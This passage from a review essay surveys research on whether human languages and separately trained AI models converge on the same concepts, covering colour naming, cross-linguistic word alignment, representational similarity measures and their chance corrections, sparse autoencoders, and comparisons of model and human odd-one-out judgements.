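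The theory also needs to explain how efficient colour words arise, since nobody designs them. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated speakers with neural networks. When each generation learned from the previous one and also used its words to communicate, the networks developed efficient colour-naming systems similar to human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

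### Which meanings share a word

Researchers can also compare concepts by looking at which meanings languages express with a single word. In Lakhota, a language of North and South Dakota, *wi* means both "sun" and "moon". If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two meanings, people probably find those meanings closely related.

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, used dictionaries of 81 languages chosen to represent different families and regions. They translated 22 meanings related to the sky and landscape into each language, then translated the results back to find what else those words meant. The meanings formed three clusters. One contained water and related things, another contained stone and mountain, and a looser one linked earth and sky.

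The researchers then grouped the languages by region, climate and other features, and built a tree for each group showing which meanings were closest. To compare two trees, they took every set of three meanings and checked whether the trees agreed on which two belonged together. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets. Unrelated trees would disagree on two-thirds, so these two groups agreed more often than chance would predict, but on fewer than half the sets.

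Youn and colleagues conclude that the structure is mainly universal, because differences between groups were no larger than random sampling of languages would produce. That is weak evidence against cultural influence, since a study of only 22 meanings could easily miss a moderate effect. Languages may also have borrowed some of the patterns from each other. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025) cites evidence from Europe that unrelated languages borrow such patterns more readily than the words themselves.

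### How everyday words relate

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from ten families in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They used embeddings based on the contexts in which words appear in Wikipedia. For each word, they found its 100 closest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close in another. In English, for example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.51 to 0.55. The French equivalents are much further from *beau*, at 0.20 to 0.32, which lowers the alignment score for "beautiful" and *beau*.

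The score is a correlation, so 1 means the neighbours have exactly the same pattern of closeness. Even embeddings from two different collections of English text scored only 0.53 on average.

| Meaning | Average score across languages |
|---|---|
| Number words, units of time and close relatives (highest-scoring words) | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
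| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a word was and how well it matched across languages. If the world determined our concepts directly, we might expect words for visible, tangible things to match best. Instead, the best matches came from small systems with a tight internal structure, such as numbers. But people invented the decimal system and the twelve-month calendar, and many societies adopted them from others, so these high scores are poor evidence of independent convergence. The local system also matters. Danish has irregular number words, such as its word for 60, which comes from "three times twenty", and these match other languages' number words less well than its regular ones do.

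Languages also matched better when their speakers shared more of 92 cultural traits, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for distance and shared ancestry. This seems to contradict Youn and colleagues, so Thompson's team built a second measure, based on which meanings share a word. Like Youn and colleagues, they found no significant link to culture with this measure, but it predicted people's judgements of Dutch and English translations much less well than the measure based on context. Both findings could be correct if people everywhere extend words to new meanings in similar ways but use the resulting words differently.

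*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that, across 35 languages, concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones. Languages also differed more in how they relate words from different subjects than in how they relate words within one subject. Two languages may therefore arrange animals alike and emotions alike, but differ in which emotions they associate with which animals.

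In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared words in 53 languages on 13 broad dimensions, such as colour, smell, number and emotion. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.56 on these dimensions, but 0.32 when they used each word's closest neighbours instead. They also asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 concepts on the same dimensions. A pattern common to all the speakers accounted for 66% of the variation in ratings, and differences between languages for only 4%. However, two people can agree that fire has a lot to do with touch and little to do with taste and still disagree about what counts as fire.

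Climate best predicted the remaining differences between languages. Culture had no significant independent effect in the main set of texts or in the ratings, though it did in a second set of texts. Some of the influence that Thompson and colleagues attributed to culture may therefore come from climate, which affects both what people experience and how they live.

In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used two multilingual language models to compare 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They report that sociocultural meanings match better across languages than meanings related to nature and motion. Their sociocultural group includes numbers, colours and time but not kinship, so the result partly repeats the finding about numbers and time.

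The agreement was also very low. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.13 for sociocultural meanings and 0.08 for nature and motion in one model, and 0.08 and 0.02 in the other. These correlations are so far below the agreement among Fu and colleagues' speakers that they may mostly reflect how the models represent single words out of context. Wang and colleagues accept that researchers still need to check the pattern against speakers' own judgements.

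### Did the researchers impose their own categories?

All these comparisons begin with someone's choice of what to compare. Mayr decided which birds counted as separate species, and Berlin and Kay decided which words counted as basic colour terms. Berlin and Kay also asked people about coloured chips instead of fruit, cattle or cloth. Youn and colleagues relied on dictionaries that translate into modern European languages. They acknowledge that this could be a problem, since the English word "day" can mean either daylight hours or a 24-hour period.

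These choices are more likely to exaggerate agreement than to hide it. Thompson and colleagues chose words that translate easily, which excludes concepts with no equivalent elsewhere. If even those words match imperfectly, a wider sample would probably match less well. But some results are hard to attribute to the researchers' choices. The hunters used 136 different names for the 137 species on a zoologist's list, and the zoologist's choice of species could not have produced those distinctions.

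The clusters of best examples in the World Color Survey are more open to challenge. Each chip had the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness, so some were much more vivid than others. Lindsey and colleagues discuss an analysis that found a link between how vivid the chips were and how the Hadza named them. People in different cultures might therefore choose similar examples partly because those chips stand out.

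### Shared bodies and senses

People in distant cultures have much the same eyes and brains, so their agreement might reveal more about humans than about the world. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* traces limits on colour naming to contrasts between signals from the eye's colour-sensitive cells. Zaslavsky and colleagues also build human vision into their model, by defining the similarity of two colours as how similar they look to people. Their theory would therefore predict different colour words for creatures with different eyes.

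Human-like eyes may not be enough to produce human colour categories. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested four macaques, whose colour vision is almost identical to ours. In more than 200,000 trials, a monkey saw a colour and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from four options. If the monkeys had colour categories, their mistakes should have been biased towards the most typical colour in each category. Uneven spacing in the standard colour chart explained the mistakes better than the two shared categories they first suggested. One monkey had a category that the others did not share.

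Garside and colleagues infer that shared categories require language or some similar ability. This fits the trade-off theory, since monkeys that don't discuss colours have no need to agree on them. But the test may not detect every category. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* notes that the categories this test reveals in people do not match those in the World Color Survey. And in an older experiment, pigeons switched between colour categories at consistent points, even after training on different colours.

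We can check human categories of living things against evidence that doesn't depend on how they look to us, such as whether two groups of birds interbreed and how their DNA compares. When hunters and zoologists both separate two groups of birds, and those groups don't interbreed, shared eyesight can't fully explain their agreement. Our senses still affect which divisions we notice. Birds recognise each other largely by sight and sound, as we do, whereas many insects rely on scents that we can't smell.

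### Where agreement depends on local practice

Large animals and flowering plants are the best example of distant cultures finding the same divisions in the world. Here local practice mainly affects which species people subdivide. It matters more for colour, where cultures share typical examples but differ in how many words they have and where the boundaries fall. What cultures share about kinship is more abstract still. Societies use a limited range of efficient systems, but "uncle" may have no exact equivalent in another language.

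Numbers and units of time match very well wherever people have adopted the same counting system and calendar. Most other everyday words match less well, and the differences follow ancestry, climate and way of life. Thompson and colleagues note, for example, that languages in colder places are more likely to have separate words for ice and snow. Wentworth's hypothesis allows for that difference. The low scores for "feather" and "branch" are harder to interpret, because speakers of two languages may have different concepts of a branch, or they may have the same concept and talk about branches in different contexts.

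## Do separately trained AI models learn the same concepts?

AI models can differ much more than people from distant cultures do. One may learn only from photographs and another only from text, and engineers can change a model's design while keeping its data the same. Models trained on the same kind of data agree closely, while image and text models agree on broad categories but much less on detail. It is hard to tell how much of this agreement comes from the world rather than from people, because most models learn from material that people made.

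### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, and a good enough model of either should recover those objects.

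Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. A vision model represents each picture and a language model represents each caption, although neither model needs to have seen the two together. They tested whether pictures that were close in the vision model had captions that were close in the language model, and found that this was true more often when the language model was more capable.

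They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that neither loses any information. Events would then occur together as often in pictures as in text, so a model that learns which things go together should learn the same associations from either. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) highlights the one-to-one assumption, which real data do not satisfy. "A red car" describes millions of different pictures, and a picture of a car doesn't show that it is overdue for a service. The paper also objects that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't literally converge to it.

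### Two measures of agreement

Most of the dispute over this hypothesis concerns how to measure agreement. One common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It compares two models' tables of similarities in three steps:

1. For each model, take the lists of numbers for every pair of items, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The result is a table of how similar each item is to every other.
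2. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. Without this step, two models could score highly just by making everything similar to everything else.
3. Multiply the two tables, A and B, entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the size of each table:

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√ΣAᵢⱼ² × √ΣBᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means one table is a constant multiple of the other. Rotating all the points in a model, or moving them all apart by the same factor, doesn't change the score.

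The other measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares which items are closest to each other and ignores how far apart they are. For each item, a researcher lists the k nearest items in each model and calculates what share appears on both lists. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a heron have captions among the ten nearest to the heron's caption, the heron scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on this measure, with k = 10, because they found only a weak trend with CKA.

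### What unrelated models would score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that both measures give unrelated models a score above zero. For the neighbour measure, the chance score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

We can apply this to a real pair of models. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the neighbour score on the Wikipedia pictures is 0.135, so on average the two lists of ten have 1.35 items in common, compared with 0.1 by chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) corrects for chance with the same formula as kappa, the measure of agreement between raters:

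(0.135 − 0.0098) / (1 − 0.0098) ≈ 0.126

The correction makes little difference here, but it can greatly change CKA scores, because CKA's chance score grows with the width of the models (how many numbers they use for each item) relative to the number of items. CKA is equivalent to adding up the squared correlations between every coordinate in one model and every coordinate in the other. In unrelated models these correlations are small, but their squares are never negative, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

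*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact chance score as √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and P₁ and P₂ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent directions in which each model's points spread out. With 1,024 items, two models with 100 effective dimensions each would score 100/1,023, or about 0.10, by chance. With 400 each, they would score about 0.39. A study comparing small models with large ones could therefore report rising agreement when only the models' width had changed.

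Choosing the best layers inflates scores further. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation, and researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs, and even if all the scores were due to chance, the highest would be well above the typical one. Larger models tend to have more layers, so this again inflates their scores more.

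Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which caption goes with which picture and rerunning the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. Suppose two wide models have a raw CKA of 0.45, and only 5% of shuffles score above 0.39. The corrected score is (0.45 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39), or about 0.10.

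Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with scale. The correlation between neighbour similarity and capability stayed near 0.85. They also found that two models can give an item the same neighbours but place those neighbours at different distances. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items are near each other.

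### Does overall similarity really stop rising?

Shi and colleagues agree that a correction is needed but think this one can remove a real trend. Layers differ in effective dimension, and therefore in their chance level of CKA. When researchers shuffle the captions and take the best pair of layers, they tend to get the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the most real agreement. The correction can then subtract one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

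They checked this on four families of language models by correlating CKA with model size, using the best pair of layers:

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

If the fall from 0.68 to −0.85 were real, larger LLaMA models would agree less with vision models than smaller ones do. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend had the same direction as the uncorrected one in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall similarity remains an open question. Neighbour scores avoid the problem because every pair of layers has the same chance level.

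Neither trend is very secure, though. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues used the same procedure on the middle layers of BLOOMZ, agreement rose with size (correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours). Without the cut-off, agreement fell with size (−1.00 and −0.92). Two of the four families also had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

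Shi and colleagues explain the larger disagreement by arranging the tests by strength in what mathematicians call a lattice. Two models that pass a strong test, such as agreeing on every distance, must also pass a weaker one, such as agreeing on every item's neighbours, but they can pass the weaker test and fail the stronger. For example, if one model exaggerated all the long distances, each item's neighbours would stay the same but the two models' CKA score would fall.

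Vision and language models disagree about which items are further apart, not just about how much further, which would be a fairly trivial disagreement. For each pair of models, Shi and colleagues looked for the best way to stretch one model's distances to match the other's while keeping them in the same order. Beyond a simple change of scale and starting point, this stretching typically accounted for about 0.1% or less of the mismatch in distances.

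*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers found the shortest network of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. After correction, this number also rose with capability, but not when the lengths of the links had to match too. But any such network links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the new measure, like the old one, mostly captures agreement about nearest neighbours.

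### Broad categories and fine detail

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, few are closely alike. If only two show cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in any reasonable model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested larger collections. With 15 million pictures, the overlap between nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The nearest neighbour of a car picture in DINOv2 might now be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in OpenLLaMA might be a caption about the same make of car.

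An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the level expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection that large. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same test, so a larger collection does not eliminate all agreement. When Koepke and colleagues instead enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection, counting the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

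Shi and colleagues object that part of the fall comes from a change in what is measured, because the ten nearest items out of millions are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. This is true, but it supports the view that agreement depends on how fine a distinction we ask about, as their own measurements also suggest. When they increased a set of pictures from 256 to 16,384, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Judging by their typical rates of decline, pairs of vision models lost a little over half of their overlap. Pairs of language models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training lost about 4%.

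Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the lack of agreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for each of a large set of pictures. Longer descriptions improved agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, a vision model's distances correlated with a language model's only 51% to 58% as strongly as two good vision models' distances correlated with each other. Language models from different families, reading the same descriptions, ordered pictures within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So language models represent fine detail consistently, but differently from vision models.

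Studies differ on whether newer language models keep getting closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that agreement levelled off among those that did best on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that agreement keeps rising if the captions are informative enough. It also finds that separately trained vision and language models can agree as closely as models trained to link pictures with text, but still agree far less than two models of the same kind.

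### Untrained models can agree too

Before training, a neural network's settings are random numbers, so it has learned no concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 trained language models on 800 reasoning problems, then compared untrained versions of the same models. The untrained models were more alike on both measures of similarity. Their average CKA was 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained models, and their neighbour overlap was 0.592, against 0.435.

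These are raw scores, but the result for neighbours clearly holds after correcting for chance. Usama and Chang used five neighbours, which gives a chance score of 5/799, or about 0.006. Correcting for this lowers the untrained score to 0.589 and the trained score to 0.431.

The CKA result is less certain. If the untrained models had about 520 effective dimensions, their chance score would be 520/799, or 0.65, and their corrected score would be (0.864 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.61. They would then no longer score higher than the trained models, even if the trained models' chance score were zero. The networks are wide enough for this to be possible, so the CKA comparison is inconclusive without a measurement of effective dimension.

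Untrained networks can agree about which items are neighbours, presumably because they are given the same text. Even a random network tends to give similar outputs for two problems that share many words. Shuffling can't remove this agreement, because it tests only whether two models respond to the same items in related ways. Untrained models are a separate baseline, which shows how much agreement exists before any learning.

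Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the opposite result for neighbours. In the middle layers of one pair of language models, neighbour overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.06 before training to 0.18 to 0.30 afterwards. CKA fell from about 0.8 to less than 0.02, which Cárdenas Piepereit attributes to a few very large values that dominate the measure in trained models. The test used only 24 pairs of concepts, chosen so that related concepts shared no words. That choice may explain the difference from Usama and Chang, since an untrained network has little besides shared words to connect related concepts.

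*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports a neighbour overlap of about 0.35 between untrained language models from different families. An overlap of 0.4 between two trained language models would therefore be weak evidence that they learned the same concepts, even though it is far above the chance level for shuffled data. The much lower score of 0.135 for pictures and captions may be better evidence, because a picture and its caption share no surface features, so untrained vision and language models should agree hardly more than by chance.

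### Looking for individual concepts

These scores all describe whole collections of items, so they can't show what any single representation stands for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an old problem from philosophy. A system might have an internal state that occurs whenever it sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. That state could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Comparing two systems wouldn't settle which, even if their responses matched exactly. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, so researchers need to look inside models as well as compare their similarity tables.

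The concepts inside a model are hard to identify because a single number in its internal state often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal states of a larger one. Its encoder turns each internal state into a long list of features, nearly all of which must be zero. Its decoder rebuilds the state from the few that are not zero, and training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt state is close to the original. People can often describe what makes a feature active. For example, one feature responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

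If these features are the model's real concepts, two sparse autoencoders for the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting numbers. They used an algorithm to pair the features from two runs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoders as when they compared decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

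By this standard, two runs on a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, a very specialised concept but one that people would recognise as coherent. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. On average, though, the shared features were easier to describe. Training for longer increased the overlap, and extracting more features reduced it. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features were shared in another small model, GPT-2, but they extracted fewer features and used a different type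 of autoencoder.

This disagreement can't come from the language model's concepts, because both runs examined the same model. Some of it is a difference in level of detail. A feature in a short list may correspond to several narrower ones in a longer list, much as SAREF4BLDG has one class for building spaces where Brick has several. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder divides up a model's internal states in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses. Dupré would say much the same about the classifications used by botanists and timber merchants. The result also limits what we can learn by comparing two different models. If two runs on one model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two models would not be evidence that their concepts differ.

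*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the matching problem by training one autoencoder on several models. The autoencoder uses a single list of features to rebuild every model's internal states, with a separate decoder for each model, so it is easy to see which features are active in all of them. But the training favors common features, so the method is more like deliberately merging ontologies than comparing independent ones.

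### Shared attributes, different weights

Models might share concepts even if sparse autoencoders do not identify them consistently. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that each representation is roughly a sum of attributes. For example, a model might represent a lemon by adding directions for "yellow", "sour" and "fruit". These attributes depend on the lemon, so they would be the same in every model, but models would differ in how much they weight each attribute and in random error.

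This would explain why models agree more on neighbours than on distances. A lemon and a lime share most of their attributes, so they are close in any model with small enough errors. How much closer the lemon is to a lime than to a yellow car depends on the weight of "yellow", which varies between models. In support, Bangachev and colleagues found that vision and language models often agreed better when compared on sparse features instead of raw representations. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because two lists of features can make the same items similar without matching feature by feature, just as two catalogues can group the same books under different headings.

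Their account also predicts that models should agree better about common words, because more examples reduce random error. If the error shrinks in the usual statistical way, a word that appears four times as often should have half the error. Bangachev and colleagues found a strong positive link between word frequency and agreement among language models and text encoders, which turn passages of text into embeddings. Some disagreement about rare words may therefore come from too little data and fade with more training.

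### Translation without paired examples

A stricter test is to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of which ones correspond. This can work only if both models arrange their embeddings in much the same pattern.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating embeddings from one text encoder to another. It learns to convert each encoder's embeddings into a common space and back, using separate collections of embeddings with no matched pairs. To test it, the researchers translated one encoder's embedding of a document and checked which of the second encoder's embeddings was closest.

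| Translation into | Method | Average similarity to the right embedding | Right document ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTR | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% |
| GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% |
| GTE | Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% |

Optimal transport is an older method that matches two clouds of points by moving one onto the other with the least total movement. Its similarity for GTE was 0.85, nearly as high as vec2vec's, but it never ranked the right document first and placed it about 2,700th on average. GTE's embeddings are presumably close together, so a translation can be near the right one and just as near thousands of others. With no translation, the right document ranked about 4,100th on average, which suggests that there were roughly 8,000 to choose from.

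Text encoders must therefore share a good deal of fine structure, since broad categories alone could not pick out one document among thousands. We should expect this, given Roads and Love's finding that a concept can be identified by its position among many others. Translation between vision and language is much less advanced. Koepke and colleagues note that one successful attempt to match pictures to words without paired examples used sets of only about 100 categories, and they doubt that such results extend to large, realistic collections.

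### Shared design and shared data

Two text encoders are hardly independent. They usually have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their agreement could come from the similar designs or the overlapping text.

Models with different designs still agree to some extent. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers, the design behind most language models, with state-space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Trained models of the two types had very similar neighbours for 10,000 words and word parts. But all the models divided text into the same pieces, so they shared a vocabulary from the start.

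Other evidence suggests that design matters a good deal. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. The predictors all had the same design but received their pictures through different vision models. Those connected to transformers mostly grew more alike during training, while the one connected to an older, convolutional network did not. That predictor also performed much worse, completing 26% of one set of pushing tasks while the others completed at least 68%. Its different representation may therefore reflect poor learning as much as the vision model's design.

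Cárdenas Piepereit used paired examples to try to convert one language model's internal states into another's. Among three models that process text from left to right, the conversion picked out the right question from 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. With a fourth model that processes text in both directions, it did no better than chance. Inserting the converted states into a working model changed its answers as intended for only one of three pairs, so similar representations are evidently not always interchangeable.

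Shared data are harder to rule out as an explanation for this agreement. Gröger and colleagues tested five families of vision models. One had learned to predict categories that people assigned to pictures, and two had learned from pictures with captions, so human concepts had already shaped all three. The other two, DINOv2 and MAE, learn from pictures alone, so their agreement with language models is better evidence that the world has divisions that different learners find. But people took those pictures, usually of things they have words for and with the subject near the middle. A stronger test would use pictures that nobody chose, such as frames from cameras fixed at random places, which no study described here has done.

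## Do AI models' concepts match human ones?

AI models learn largely from words and pictures that people made, so we should expect them to pick up many human concepts. Language and vision models do group everyday objects such as animals, food and vehicles much as people do, but they often rely on different features, and they differ from people over which members of a group are typical. Agreement can also fail badly when somebody searches for a picture that a model and a person will classify differently.

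Models can match people in behaviour, in internal structure or in generalisation. Suppose that a mushroom expert and a model sort 1,000 photographs into edible and poisonous mushrooms and always agree. Their behaviour matches, but their internal structure is very different, because the expert looks at gills and stems while the model looks for a basket, having learned from photographs in which most of the edible mushrooms had already been picked. The model will also generalise differently, classifying a poisonous mushroom as edible if it is in a basket. Researchers have a lot of evidence about behaviour, less about internal structure and least about generalisation.

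### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists can compare concepts without asking for definitions. They show people three things and ask which is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third item affects how similar the other two seem. According to *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine.

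To find out what lies behind such choices, a program looks for a short list of dimensions, such as "food" or "metal", and gives each object a weight of zero or more on each one. The similarity of two objects, S, is the sum of the products of their weights. The predicted probability that someone pairs objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is:

P(i with j) = e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))

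Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink, and the weights are 2 and 0 for a tomato, 1 and 2 for both milk and wine, and 0 and 0 for a table. The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and that of milk and wine is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The formula then gives the table a 79% chance of being the odd one out among tomato, milk and table, and the tomato a 91% chance among tomato, milk and wine.

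The program starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible, while keeping most weights at or near zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. They can do the same with a model's choices and compare the two lists of dimensions.

### Two chatbots and 1,854 objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to ChatGPT-3.5, using a name and description of each object, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using photographs. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. The researchers used the 4.7 million sets that 12,340 people had already judged, then extracted 66 dimensions from each model to compare with 66 from the human answers.

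Two dimensions counted as strongly related if the objects' weights on them had a correlation above 0.4. By that standard, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart.

| Who has the dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| People and both models | Animals, food, electronics, transport |
| People only | White, red, black, tubular, spherical |
| Models only | Vegetables, frozen treats, headwear, livestock |

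Most of the dimensions found only in models are finer versions of human ones. For example, models have separate dimensions for vegetables and nuts, which Du and colleagues suggest people group under a general food dimension. Gemini's insect dimension, however, overlaps two human ones, because people place insects partly under animals and partly under disgusting things.

The missing colours are a bigger difference, because no combination of categories like "food" and "headwear" will pick out red things. ChatGPT may have lacked colour dimensions because it was given general descriptions of each kind of object. A language model's choices became more like people's when it was given descriptions of the individual photographs. But Gemini was given the photographs themselves and still had no dimension for red or black.

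These differences hardly affect broad categories. When the researchers used the dimensions to predict which of 18 categories an object belonged to, they were right 87% of the time with the human dimensions, 83% with ChatGPT's and 78% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance.

Du and colleagues also compared models' answers with their internal representations of objects. For Qwen2-VL, a small model that takes both pictures and text, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those based on its internal representations had a correlation of only 0.42. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers took the representations from the part of the model that processes pictures, while the answers also depend on the rest of the model. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49.

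Both chatbots are several generations out of date. A small test of GPT-4 on 2,171 triplets still found notable differences from people. Two other studies tested later models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used concepts derived from LLaMA3-70B to predict human choices, but its accuracy fell below the 68% limit set by how often people agree with one another. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* found that when GPT-4o and people judged materials instead of objects, they picked the same odd one out 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

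None of this is good evidence of independent convergence, because language models are trained on millions of sentences that treat food and animals as categories. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models arrange concepts much like Wikidata, a public knowledge base that anyone can edit. But Wikidata is closely linked to Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on.

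### Classifiers that go by appearance

Image classifiers err in the opposite direction from ChatGPT. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so for each triplet of photographs they took its choice to be the pair with the most similar internal representations. They extracted 70 dimensions from 20 million triplets, using 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. A newer method of analysis gave 68 dimensions for people.

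The network's similarity table had a correlation of 0.55 with the human one, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlations of the other pairs declined gradually. Dimensions that appear to match can still differ in content. The network's animal dimension gave very low weights to some animals and high weights to cages and mesh, presumably because animals in photographs are often behind them.

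Two experts then judged whether each dimension was about appearance or meaning, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while most of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. The same was true of four other networks, although CLIP, which learned to connect pictures with captions, was closer to people.

People therefore fall between the language model, which neglected colour and shape, and the classifiers, which relied on them too much. Kulveit would expect this of learners with different data and tasks. An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), also supports this. It found that a vision model's training data and objective affected how well it matched people, but its size and design had almost no effect. Models represented food and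 animals well, and royal or sports-related objects poorly. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so photographs alone would give little reason to group them.

Mahner and colleagues also looked at why people and the network made each choice. They removed one dimension at a time and checked which removal changed the predicted choice most. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons, which counting matching answers would have missed.

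### Animals, dogs and breeds of dog

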